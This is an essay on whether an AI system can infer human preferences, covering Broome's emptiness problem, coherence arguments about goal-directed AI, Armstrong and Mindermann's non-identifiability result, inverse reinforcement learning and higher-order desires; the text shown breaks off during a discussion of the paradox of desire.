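Choices that look inconsistent are sometimes consistent once the options are described more fully. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes a case from Amartya Sen in which a friend offers you two desserts and will eat whichever you leave. You take a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. But when the choice is between the two apples, you politely take the small one. These preferences form a circle only if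 we ignore that you care about manners as well as fruit. Taking the big apple and leaving your friend the small one is a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving her an orange.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes a man called Maurice who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Maurice explains that staying home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome.

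So we split "home" into two outcomes: "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down mountaineering". Maurice now has a perfectly good ranking:

1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down mountaineering

But he could split outcomes this way whatever he chose. If he chooses between two options at a time, nobody can offer him a choice between mountaineering and "home, having turned down Rome", because once mountaineering is on offer, staying home means turning down mountaineering. So no choice he makes could show that his preferences are circular. Broome called this the emptiness problem. If people may split outcomes as finely as they like, transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choices.

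Broome was arguing against what Mamou calls moderate Humeanism. David Hume wrote that a man can prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason. A moderate Humean agrees that no preference is irrational by itself, but thinks a person's preferences must be consistent with each other. Broome argued in his book and in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that this position is unstable. If consistency doesn't rule out any pattern of choice, the moderate Humean permits every pattern, just as an extreme Humean does.

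He suggested two ways to restore the rule's content. The first is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to let Maurice distinguish as many outcomes as he likes, but require him to be indifferent between any two whose differences give him no rational ground for preferring one. If the fear of looking like a coward is not a good enough ground, his preferences are irrational under both. Under the first, the two ways of staying home are the same outcome, so his preferences are circular again. Under the second, he has to rank them equally, but his new list puts one at the top and the other at the bottom.

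Either way, somebody has to judge which differences it is rational to care about, and a Humean thinks nobody is entitled to make that judgement for Maurice. An AI that aims to satisfy preferences faces the same difficulty. If it adopted one of Broome's rules, it would sometimes ignore things its principal cares about, on the grounds that he ought not to care about them.

James Dreier, in a 1996 reply that Mamou discusses, tried to avoid this by asking whether Maurice cares that going mountaineering, in this case, means not staying home. If Maurice never noticed the circle in his preferences, or noticed it and didn't care, his preferences are irrational after all. If he does care, he should be able to imagine choosing between mountaineering and "home, having turned down Rome" and prefer the second, even though he can never face that choice. Dreier thinks this imagined preference justifies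 Maurice's preferences.

Mamou answers with two variations on Maurice. Mauricette makes the same three choices for different reasons. She goes mountaineering rather than stay home because she loves skiing, and goes to Rome rather than the mountains because she loves the city. But she stays home rather than go to Rome, because Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed home. Her choices make sense, although nothing suggests that she prefers any version of staying home to skiing, so Dreier's imagined preference isn't necessary. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that the relief of avoiding homesickness means more to her than skiing. She has the preference Dreier asks for, but it doesn't explain her circle of choices, so it isn't sufficient either. Dreier could ask about every imaginary comparison, but Maurice would then have to consider a great many of them before choosing a holiday.

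This objection seems right against Dreier's exact test, but it is weaker against the general idea of asking people. Mauricette can tell us that she gets homesick, which is more useful than her answer to any one imaginary choice.

Philip Pettit (1991) thought the problem shows that decision theory is incomplete. The theory starts from a person's attitudes to outcomes but has no rule for when two outcomes are the same. Pettit argued that people want outcomes for their properties. Someone may want to see a film tonight but not want to disappoint his mother, who hoped to spend the evening with him, and going out would mean both seeing the film and disappointing her. Pettit thought we have to rely on our everyday understanding of what people care about to decide which outcomes to distinguish. Mamou agrees that the theory is incomplete but finds Pettit's case for relying on everyday psychology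 unconvincing.

Mamou's own answer is that anyone who describes a decision implicitly claims to have included everything relevant that the person cares about. If "home, Rome, mountaineering" is a complete description, Maurice is irrational. If he also cares about looking like a coward, that description is incomplete, and he is rational under the fuller one. He can't claim that both are complete. Decision theory doesn't determine which description is correct, so moderate Humeans, who only make a claim about consistency once a description is in place, do not become extreme ones. Mamou thinks we should choose descriptions using a separate theory, which does not yet exist.

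That may save the moderate Humean's position, but it is little help to anyone trying to find out what Maurice prefers. Mamou uses an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) as an illustration. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the same options are described in terms of deaths, most would rather take a one-third chance that nobody dies than accept 400 deaths for certain. Economists usually treat these choices as clearly inconsistent, but they are inconsistent only if people care about nothing except how many live and die. If "400 die" and "200 are saved" count as different outcomes, the choices are consistent, and an AI that counted them as different would have no reason to treat the change in preference as an error.

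In Richard Jeffrey's more flexible version of decision theory, the value of an option does not depend on how finely we divide it, but as Mamou notes, this still leaves open what Maurice was really choosing between. Suppose Maurice gives staying home a value of 10 if he does not look like a coward and 0 if he does, and thinks each equally likely. Then "home" is worth 5 (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0). If Rome is worth 7 and mountaineering 4, "home" falls between them and his preferences no longer form a circle. But Maurice would then choose Rome over home, and he does not. He will say that when we offered him Rome, the option he considered was staying home without looking like a coward, which he values at 10.

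But we can test Maurice's explanation if we hold him to it. If he goes mountaineering only to avoid looking like a coward, he should stay home when nobody will find out what he turned down. If we make him the offer in secret and he still goes, he can say that he doesn't want to feel like a coward either, but that is a new explanation, and we can ask what it predicts. Choices can refute a redescription only if it predicts more than the choice it was introduced to explain.

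### Any policy maximises something

AI researchers ran into the emptiness problem when they tried to predict how a very capable system would behave. Many of them relied on coherence arguments, which hold that an agent whose choices don't maximise expected utility will sometimes do worse than it could have, by its own standards. This might happen to Maurice through what philosophers call a money pump. If he has a ticket to Rome, he should be willing to pay a euro to stay home instead, another euro to go mountaineering instead of staying home, and a third to go to Rome instead of mountaineering. He ends up with the same ticket and 3 euros less.

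A highly capable AI would presumably notice that it was losing money and stop, so the argument is that we should expect it to maximise expected utility. Many people then conclude that it will be goal-directed, meaning it will consistently steer the world towards particular outcomes, which is dangerous if its goal is even slightly wrong.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. An agent's policy is the complete rule for what it does after each possible history of the world. We can define a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which the agent always does what the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. The agent gets 1 by following the policy, and it could never get more. (Shah awards the 1 separately at each step, but the result is the same.) This works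 for a robot that twitches at random, and for Maurice while he trades his way back to Rome. We need only suppose that he values the history in which he makes those three trades.

Shah argues that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem rules out no behavior if we see only what an agent does in a world without chance. Most of its axioms concern gambles, so the only requirement left is that the agent's preferences be transitive. Each time the agent acts, we see it choose one history over others, and it is easy to construct a transitive ranking with the chosen history at the top.

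Shah rejects only the inference that a system must be goal-directed because it is intelligent. He does not claim that advanced AI will be harmless. People may still build goal-directed systems, for example because such systems are useful, but that is a separate argument.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes a different step. Writers on AI often cite theorems that supposedly show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley goes through these theorems and finds that none of them shows this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for instance, is not about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes that the agent has transitive preferences and can compare any two options.

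Thornley thinks completeness, the last of these assumptions, is the one an advanced AI could most easily do without. Someone with a gap in her preferences, like the person torn between law and music, might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even with a dollar added to the egg. She too can be money-pumped, since she might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. But she can avoid this by never taking anything she ranks below something she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she keeps the album, and she doesn't mind because she never preferred the egg to it. Thornley proves that such a rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later.

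Shah's claim that every agent maximises expected utility is compatible with Thornley's description of an agent that does not. Shah's claim concerns behaviour, and his utility function can rank whole histories in any way that fits that behaviour. Thornley's concerns an agent's preferences between specified prizes, and no utility function over prizes can represent a failure to rank the egg and the album. Thornley's rule even makes the agent look rather like Maurice to an observer, because whether she will accept the egg in exchange for the album depends on what she turned down earlier.

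### Why coherence is not always empty

The best reply to Shah accepts his construction but limits what the utility function may depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers an agent that cares only about the final state, in a world without chance. For example, a robot in a three-room house can stay where it is or move to any other room at each step, and it cares only about which room it ends up in. Its policy is always to stay put.

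If the robot starts in the kitchen, it stays there even though it could go to the hall or the bedroom, so the kitchen must be at least as good as either. The same reasoning applies if it starts in the hall or the bedroom, so the three rooms must be equally good. The policy therefore fits only a utility function that gives every room the same value, and it can't be the best way to pursue any real goal about rooms. This is close to the test for shoppers. The robot chooses the kitchen over the hall and the hall over the kitchen, and we set aside the explanation that it is indifferent to everything. Afriat's theorem does the same by assuming that there is always something the shopper would like a little better.

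The result no longer holds if we let the robot care about what happens along the way. If we rewarded it at every step for staying still, its policy would be perfect. johnswentworth concludes that coherence is about whether a system maximises utility over some specific thing, not whether it maximises some utility function over anything. johnswentworth thinks people who object that everything maximises utility have usually misunderstood the arguments, but exempts Shah, who knew the point was misleading by itself and used it to make a different one.

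The theorem rules out every real goal only if the policy's contradictions link all the final states together. Suppose the robot stays put in the kitchen and the hall but always leaves the bedroom for the kitchen. Its choices between the kitchen and the hall still contradict each other, but a utility function that gives 1 to both of them and 0 to the bedroom fits its policy. The proof also assumes that the robot always knows what state the world is in. johnswentworth says that uncertainty about this would break the proof, and real AI systems face such uncertainty all the time.

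So Shah and his critics don't really disagree about the mathematics. The critics need a further reason to think that an advanced AI will have preferences mostly about later states of the world, and they may well have one. If developers grade a system only on its results, they will tend to get a system that produces those results, and policies that go round in circles will score badly. But this is a claim about how people train AI, so it doesn't follow from the theorems, and evidence could support or undermine it.

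Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, takes a middle position, that coherence arguments may give someone a reason against behaviour even when they don't rule it out. Maurice is free to value his three pointless trades for their own sake. But if he also wants money for other things, he has some reason to stop, because each lap costs him 3 euros. How strong that reason is depends on what else he wants, so this too requires an assumption about his preferences that doesn't follow from transitivity.

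### Who decides which differences count

A claim about someone's preferences can conflict with her choices once we limit which differences between outcomes may matter and rule out indifference to everything. None of the theorems determines that limit. Economists set it when they describe baskets by the quantities of each good and ignore the day of the week. Choi and colleagues set it when they counted tokens in blue and red accounts. With the robot, whoever builds the model sets it by deciding that only the final room matters. Broome would set it by what it is rational to care about, and Dreier would let Maurice set it.

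This is a problem for the absorption argument. To include people who object to an AI making decisions for them, its defenders had to count the whole history of the world, including who decided what, as part of the outcome. But anything a person does maximises some utility function over whole histories. So the more broadly defenders define "outcome" to make every concern a preference, the less a person's choices can show that an AI has got her preferences wrong.

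But a defender can keep both the concern and the test. Suppose Ana turns down an AI's excellent treatment plan and accepts a slightly worse one from her doctor. The AI could conclude that she prefers worse treatment, or that she cares who decides. For the reasons that apply to Maurice, it should not adopt whichever explanation fits without testing it. If she cares who decides, she will probably also turn down a slightly better mortgage that an AI chose for her. If she happily accepts the mortgage, the AI should doubt that explanation or ask her what makes medicine different.

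Ana is usually the best person to set the limit, because she knows better than an engineer which differences she cares about. But she has to set it before the AI looks at the choices it is trying to explain. Otherwise she, or an AI speaking for her, could always explain away a contradiction by making a further distinction. This method works best for decisions that come up repeatedly. Ana will choose between whole futures for humanity at most once, so no later choice of the same kind could contradict what an AI thinks that choice revealed. The AI would have to rely on what she tells it and what it can infer from her smaller decisions.

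## Whether choices show which preferences a person has

An AI could watch someone make consistent choices for years and still not know what she prefers, because the same choices can fit opposite preferences.

Suppose Vera smokes a cigarette in every break at work. She may smoke because she likes it, but her behaviour depends both on what she wants and on how she turns her wants into action, and we observe only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent what a person wants by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner p turns R into the person's behaviour, which is described by a policy π, so p(R) = π. An observer who knows only π has to work out both p and R.

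At least three explanations fit Vera's cigarette:

| Vera's planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking | What she does | What an AI serving that reward would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: picks the highest reward | +1 | 0 | Smokes | Keep her supplied |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Smokes | Take her cigarettes away |
| Indifferent: smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Smokes | Nothing in particular |

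Watching Vera for longer does not show which explanation is right. If she stops smoking when a packet reaches 20 euros, we can add to the first explanation that she values money, and to the second that she hates having it. Any reward function R fits her behaviour π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in one line by noting that for any R, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π.

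Researchers already knew that different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change how a person ranks their options. We can resolve other ambiguities by observing how a rational person behaves in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann identified a more serious ambiguity, which can remain however many environments we observe, because the person may not be rational.

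The AI can't avoid this problem by acting cautiously, either. Everitt and colleagues (2017) showed that when an AI can't rule out any reward function, every policy has some reward function by which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose by any reward function.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor does not rule out an anti-rational Vera, even though she sounds like a needlessly complicated hypothesis. They measure how complex a planner and reward function are by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. To turn any explanation of Vera's behaviour into its opposite, a program only has to put one minus sign in front of the reward function and another in front of the planner, so the opposite explanation is about as simple.

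Once a program can compute Vera's policy, a few more lines of code can also attribute it to a planner that ignores rewards, or to a rational planner with a reward function like Shah's, which rewards her only for following that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these are among the simplest explanations available. Either would make preference satisfaction useless as a target. If Vera's rewards are all zero, every possible world satisfies her equally well, and the target really is empty. If she only wants to do whatever she does, she has never made a mistake that an AI could help her avoid.

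The proof assumes that the AI already knows what Vera would do in every situation, which makes the AI's task easier. It also assumes a reasonable programming language, in which steps such as adding a minus sign take little code. Someone could rig a language so that a single character stood for the correct account of Vera, but they would need to know it first.

Two explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. If we halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, as is usual, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But there is no obvious reason why the wrong explanation should be the longer one, since a program that finds the largest number is no longer than one that finds the smallest.

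Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account of a person is much more complex than the simplest ones, partly because human biases are so intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such details.

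This argument is weaker than the one from the minus signs, which doesn't depend on the conjecture. A complicated account of Vera could still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, if her behaviour really does come from her goals and biases. The supposedly simpler explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would need that account to compute her policy.

### What recent work can recover

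More recent methods can infer a good deal about preferences, but they assume that people tend to do what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that the most common model in AI is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). When β is 0, choices are random, and as β grows, the person picks the best option more reliably.

Suppose Vera smokes in 88 breaks out of 100. The natural logarithm of 88/12 is about 2, so β times the difference in utility between smoking and not smoking is about 2. If β is 1, smoking is better for her by 2, and if β is −1, it is worse for her by 2. The model predicts the same 88 cigarettes either way. Researchers rule out the second answer by requiring β to be non-negative.

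Under this model, we can tell how much Vera likes smoking only because she refused 12 times. If she had smoked in all 100 breaks, we would know only that she either likes it much more than not smoking or is very consistent. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes people who never vary, since its method needs some randomness to identify rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well and whose average shortfall shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can infer only such a person's favourite action in each situation. If Ana learns to order Thai food every evening, we can't tell whether she prefers pizza to no dinner.

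Researchers also disagree about what the randomness in people's choices represents. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare economists' methods for inferring preferences with those of machine learning. Economists usually assume that the person chose optimally each time, for reasons the researcher couldn't see. On that view, Vera may have had a sore throat on the 12 occasions when she refused a cigarette. The same mathematics can also describe her refusals as mistakes, in which case an AI that served her preferences would have offered her a cigarette on those occasions too.

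Even when everyone agrees on the model, choices may not show whether someone values a thing for itself or for what it leads to. Suppose Ana takes the train to work, and the train always arrives earlier than the bus. We could assign a reward of 1 to arriving early, or assign it to taking the train instead. Both assignments predict that she takes the train.

This is a simple case of a general result. If we ignore discounting of the future, we can choose any function h of a person's situation and add to each reward the expected change in h from her current situation to the next, without changing her behaviour. For Ana, h is 1 when she has arrived early and 0 otherwise, which moves the reward from arriving to taking the train. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of data from the same environment removes this ambiguity.

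But if the bus becomes faster, the two reward functions make different predictions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that we can identify someone's rewards, up to a constant, by observing her in two environments that differ enough. So we can solve this problem by experiment if we have the right model of how she makes decisions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the model is wrong, the method still gives a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own.

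These methods can be very useful despite their assumptions. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used 110 million trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Hardly anyone disputes that drivers want to avoid traffic. Smoking is a harder case, because people seriously disagree about whether smokers want to smoke.

### Which choices count as mistakes

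An AI could avoid concluding that Vera is anti-rational if its designers told it what kinds of mistakes people make. They could list known biases, but as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, they might miss some important ones. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests collecting behaviour on tasks where we already know the rewards, and using that data to learn how behaviour relates to rewards. For example, we could see what mistakes people make when they try to win at chess and look for similar mistakes elsewhere.

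Whether such mistakes carry over from chess to smoking is an empirical question. But we also have to know that the players want to win. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Anderson and colleagues (2025) inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that they want to win the game. That assumption seems safe for professionals. But Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who may want either to take Bob's money or to lose to him so that he feels flattered. If she stays in the hand, she may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to lose and have judged from Bob's confidence that he has the better hand.

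Examining Alice's brain might settle the question. If her decision depends on an estimate of her chances from the cards, and she stays in when that estimate favours her, she probably wants the money. But we can conclude this only if we know that the process in her brain is such an estimate. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the old problem of symbol grounding, or connecting symbols with what they mean. Brain scans would give us more facts about Alice, but we would still have to interpret them.

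Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* makes the same argument less formally. One reader replied that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich rather than stab himself, which seemed enough to rule out the theory that he always does what he least wants. But making the sandwich fits that theory if he wanted to stab himself. We can reject the theory only because we are confident that he did not. Armstrong answered that we can easily exclude a few absurd reward functions this way, but that a huge number of others remain, and excluding them all would amount to specifying the right one by hand. The reader thought a modest number of such examples might be enough, but neither of them had tested this.

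Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions we need "normative", because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. The label fits some assumptions better than others. The assumption that people rarely want to stab themselves looks like an ordinary belief about people, even if behaviour alone can't prove it. An assumption about how to classify Vera's smoking is more clearly normative.

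Suppose Vera throws her cigarettes away every evening and buys more every morning. We can study how nicotine affects her and predict both actions very accurately. We could still say either that she wants to quit but gives in to a craving each morning, or that she wants to smoke but gets anxious about her health each evening. To decide whether her mistake is buying the cigarettes or throwing them away, we need a view about what counts as a mistake.

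The natural way to find out what Vera wants is to ask her. If she says she wishes she had never started smoking, we learn something we did not learn from watching her smoke. Speaking is also something she does, so we could still model her as an anti-rational planner who says this because it is what she least wants to say. But anyone who takes that explanation seriously will have trouble understanding anything she says. Communication depends on assuming that people usually mean what they say, so this seems a much smaller assumption than a complete theory of human error.

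Still, her doctor's presence might be the reason she says she wants to quit. We can test this empirically by asking her again in private or offering her a free course of treatment. If it turns out that she sincerely both regrets and enjoys every cigarette, the remaining question, whether her regret should outweigh her enjoyment, is normative.

### Armstrong's stance

Armstrong later drew a more radical conclusion in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that Vera's having a particular preference is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He compares this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent to predict what it will do, although the purpose of Armstrong's stance is to work out which preferences to satisfy. He thinks evolution gave people an "empathy machine" that makes them interpret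 each other in similar ways, so the interpretation feels like a fact. An AI without that machinery could predict everything we do and still conclude that we are fully rational, and Armstrong says it "would not be wrong."

A commenter called Veedrac objected that liking one thing more than another is a real state of mind, whatever numbers we use to describe it. Some things are hotter than others even if we use a temperature scale on which hotter things get lower numbers, and even though we can't use simplicity to decide which way the scale should run. Armstrong accepted that people have preferences in a subjective sense, which they can define using empathy and self-reflection, but he denied that a generic outside observer would find any particular set of preferences in them.

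Veedrac's comparison seems right as far as it goes. Something can exist even if observers can't infer it from behaviour. Vera may know that she enjoys smoking. But the AI still needs a way to find that out, and a reason to treat her enjoyment rather than her regret as her preference. Armstrong's view fits the choice between enjoyment and regret better than it fits the enjoyment itself. Which state of mind the AI should serve depends on what we want it to do for her.

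### Is a preference a choice or a state of mind?

Some economists would say that the puzzle about Vera arises only because we think of her preferences as hidden behind her choices. In *Rational Decisions* (2009), Ken Binmore argues that we should say someone prefers a thing because she chooses it, rather than that she chooses it because she prefers it. On this view, "Vera prefers smoking" only describes what she does, so she can't have a hidden preference against it, and the anti-rational Vera isn't a rival explanation.

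Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend a similar approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that economic models are about choices, not brains, so discoveries about the brain can't refute them. Bryan Caplan, commenting on an earlier version at Econlib (2006), agreed that findings in fields about totally different things can't contradict each other, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he thought Gul and Pesendorfer came close to treating economics as separate from psychology by definition. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Burkhard Schipper argues that even standard economics has content that no procedure for observing choices could reveal.

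This definition leaves little for an AI to do for Vera. If she prefers whatever she chooses, then smoking can't go against her preferences, however much she regrets it. Economists who only want to predict cigarette sales can accept that, but an AI that acts on her behalf has to decide whether to help her quit.

Critics also object that choices depend on beliefs. Shakespeare's Romeo kills himself because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead. The philosopher Daniel Hausman points out that Romeo's choice does not show that he preferred death to a life with her. Hausman concludes that preferences are mental comparisons that take into account everything the person thinks relevant, and that they lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. Amartya Sen argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that people also act from commitment, doing things they think they should do even when they expect to be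 worse off. Gosling's man, who goes with a sinking heart to visit his depressed acquaintance, may be an example. So a choice may not show which option the person thinks would be better for them.

The problem with beliefs can also be stated mathematically. Rawat and Rust consider someone whose rewards, beliefs and concern for the future are all unknown. If she can be in two situations and has two possible actions in each, two numbers completely describe her behaviour. But Rawat and Rust count 11 unknowns: two rewards, eight beliefs about what her actions lead to, and one number for how much she discounts the future. Her probabilities have to sum to one, which reduces the total to seven, but two numbers still can't determine them all. For example, Vera might smoke because she doesn't mind dying young, or because she believes that smoking is harmless. An AI trying to help her would offer information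 only in the second case.

Constraints can also make choices a misleading guide to preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that a reward learned from people's choices can reflect beliefs and constraints that the researcher left out of the model. For example, someone who walks because she can't afford the bus will appear to prefer walking.

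Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that the argument from beliefs shows only that we need to know something about a person's mind to describe the options she is choosing between. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism, and argues that we can still define a person's preferences by her choices among those options. On this view, Romeo would count as preferring death to what he took to be life without Juliet, because he chose it.

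Critics also object that a preference defined by choices can't explain those choices. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) answers that an explanation can work by unifying many choices under one pattern, without identifying a cause. In *The specter of revealed preference theory*, Beck (2024) rejects three ways of rehabilitating the choice-based view, so the dispute remains open.

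Thoma's reply seems to answer the Romeo example. But an AI that followed it would have much the same task as under Hausman's view, because it would have to find out how people understand their options, which it can't learn from their choices alone.

### Outcomes no one has faced

An advanced AI would choose among outcomes that nobody has faced. It might have to decide between a future in which machines do all the work and one in which people still do some of it. If Ana's preferences were only patterns in her actual choices, she would have no preference between these futures, so the goal of satisfying her preferences would give the AI no basis for choosing.

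Defenders of a choice-based account can appeal to hypothetical choices. Ana may be disposed to choose one future over the other even if nobody ever offers them to her, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. But the glass is fragile because of how it is made, and Ana's disposition presumably depends on something about her mind, so relying on it brings their view much closer to Hausman's. Defenders also have to say what she knows when she makes this choice and how the futures are described to her. A short description may leave out what she would care about most, while a long course of study might change her mind. Accounts of idealised choice try to set these conditions, but no record of her actual choices can supply them.

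Sometimes even imagining a choice changes the options. Suppose Ana thinks that no single person should decide humanity's future. If we ask which future she would pick, we are asking her to imagine being that person. She might refuse to answer, or pick the future that looks best to her given that the decision is hers. We can't learn from either response how she ranks a future she chose against one that nobody chose alone. She could tell us her ranking directly, and a mentalist can accept her answer as evidence of her preference without treating it as a report of a choice.

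The AI could also extrapolate from people's past choices. Economists do this successfully when the new options resemble the old ones. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so past tax rates offered little evidence about the effect of a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred Danish drivers' preferences about cars and used them to predict the effects of other tax rates. Nobody in the data had faced those rates, but the drivers had chosen between cheaper and more expensive cars.

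Choices about work are harder to extrapolate from, because for most people work has always come with an income. Ana may value working, or she may value only what her wages buy. As with arriving early and taking the train, both explanations could fit all her choices so far but lead to opposite predictions about whether she would want to work in a world where machines provide everything. The AI could observe behaviour in a different environment by looking at people who have retired early or won a lottery. But a lottery winner still lives among people who need her help, and in the new world perhaps nobody would need Ana's.

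Ana's beliefs might not carry over either. She may have chosen her career because she believed others would always need her. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly reveals how an agent thinks the world works, which makes it harder to predict what the agent will do when conditions change.

But the AI doesn't always need to know exactly what Ana values. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new environments hold for every reward function that fits the data. If a future with clean water ranks above one without it on every plausible account of Ana's values, the AI can rely on that ranking. Where the accounts differ, as they might about a world without work, it would have to ask her or leave both futures open.

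## Preferences about the satisfaction of preferences

If an AI asks Vera what she wants, some of her answers will be about her own wants. She may say that she wants to stop craving cigarettes, or just "do whatever I want". Critics who call the preference target circular are worried about answers like the second. Whether an AI can act on such an instruction depends on how many solutions the instruction has.

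### Wanting to want something else

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of higher-order preferences in 1971. Course notes from Pomona College set out his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. If she also wants that first-order desire to be her will, she has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition.

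In one of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor who treats addicts would like to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. He has a second-order desire without a second-order volition, and an AI that missed the distinction might turn him into an addict.

Frankfurt thought that having second-order volitions is what makes someone a person. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wants his desire not to take it to win, and may say that he is moved by "a force other than his own". Another addict might have the same conflicting desires and never care which wins. Frankfurt called such creatures wantons, and counted young children and all nonhuman animals among them. An AI that helped the unwilling addict quit would be siding with him, whereas helping the wanton quit would only back one of his desires against another.

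Three years later, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed how to fit the unwilling addict into decision theory. His article, "Preference among Preferences", opened a double issue, The Journal of Philosophy's *Preference and Probability* (1974). In Jeffrey's decision theory people rank propositions, which are things that may be true or false. "Vera prefers smoking to not smoking" is a proposition too, so Vera can rank it along with everything else. She might assign these utilities, which are made up for illustration:

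| Future | Vera's utility |
| --- | --- |
| She doesn't want to smoke, and doesn't | 10 |
| She wants to smoke, and does | 6 |
| She wants to smoke, but doesn't | 4 |
| She doesn't want to smoke, but does | 0 |

While she has the craving, she would rather smoke (6) than hold out (4), but she would most like the craving to go away (10). These preferences are consistent, and an AI could act on them by offering her treatment and leaving her cigarettes alone if the treatment failed.

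A rational smoker like Vera can want to lose her preference for smoking, because she cares about whether she wants to smoke as well as whether she smokes. If she cared only about whether she smokes, she couldn't rationally want to lose that preference, since it gets her the cigarettes she prefers.

Some higher-order preferences show up in choices. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* treats a preference for preferring x to y as a taste for the act of giving up y for x. Suppose Ana doesn't mind whether she eats beans or fish, but likes being someone who gives up fish. She would rather order the beans from a menu that includes fish than from one that doesn't, although she gets the same beans either way.

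None of these preferences is circular. We can find out whether Vera craves a cigarette without first finding out whether her wish not to crave one has come true.

Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, describes Gary Watson's 1975 objection. If second-order desires matter so much, why not also look for third-order desires about them, and so on forever? If Vera's second-order desires conflict, she seems to need a higher-order desire to settle which one represents what she really wants. Frankfurt added to his theory to stop this regress.

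Watson's objection is a problem for anyone who thinks Vera's highest desire is what she really wants. The highest desire can also be the wrong one to trust. A woman whose parents taught her that dancing is sinful may wish she didn't love it, and she might be freer if she danced. How much weight each level should get depends partly on how the person would reflect on the levels, which raises further problems. But even an endless series of levels isn't circular if each preference is only about the levels below it, because an AI can work up from the bottom. The AI gets into difficulty when a preference is about a total that includes itself.

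### Wanting to be badly off

Suppose a man feels so guilty about his past crimes that he wants his life to go badly, and takes a hard, boring and insignificant job to punish himself. This example from Richard Kraut (1994) seems to be a problem for the theory that a person is well off to the extent that he gets what he wants. But Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, thinks the theory can explain it. Boredom and drudgery frustrate many of the man's desires every day, while his wish to be badly off gives him only one satisfaction. As long as that satisfaction counts for less than the frustrations, he is badly off even though he gets his wish.

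But his wish might be stronger than all his frustrations combined. Fred Feldman pointed out in 2004 that the theory then seems to contradict itself, a problem philosophers now call the paradox of desire. Skow (2009) states it with numbers in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*. A person's welfare at a moment is the total strength of his satisfied desires minus the total strength of his frustrated ones. The man's other desires contribute −6, and he also has a desire of strength 10 that his welfare be negative.

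- If that desire is satisfied, his welfare is −6 + 10 = 4. This is positive, so the desire is not satisfied.
- If that desire is frustrated, his welfare is −6 − 10 = −16. This is negative, so the desire is satisfied.

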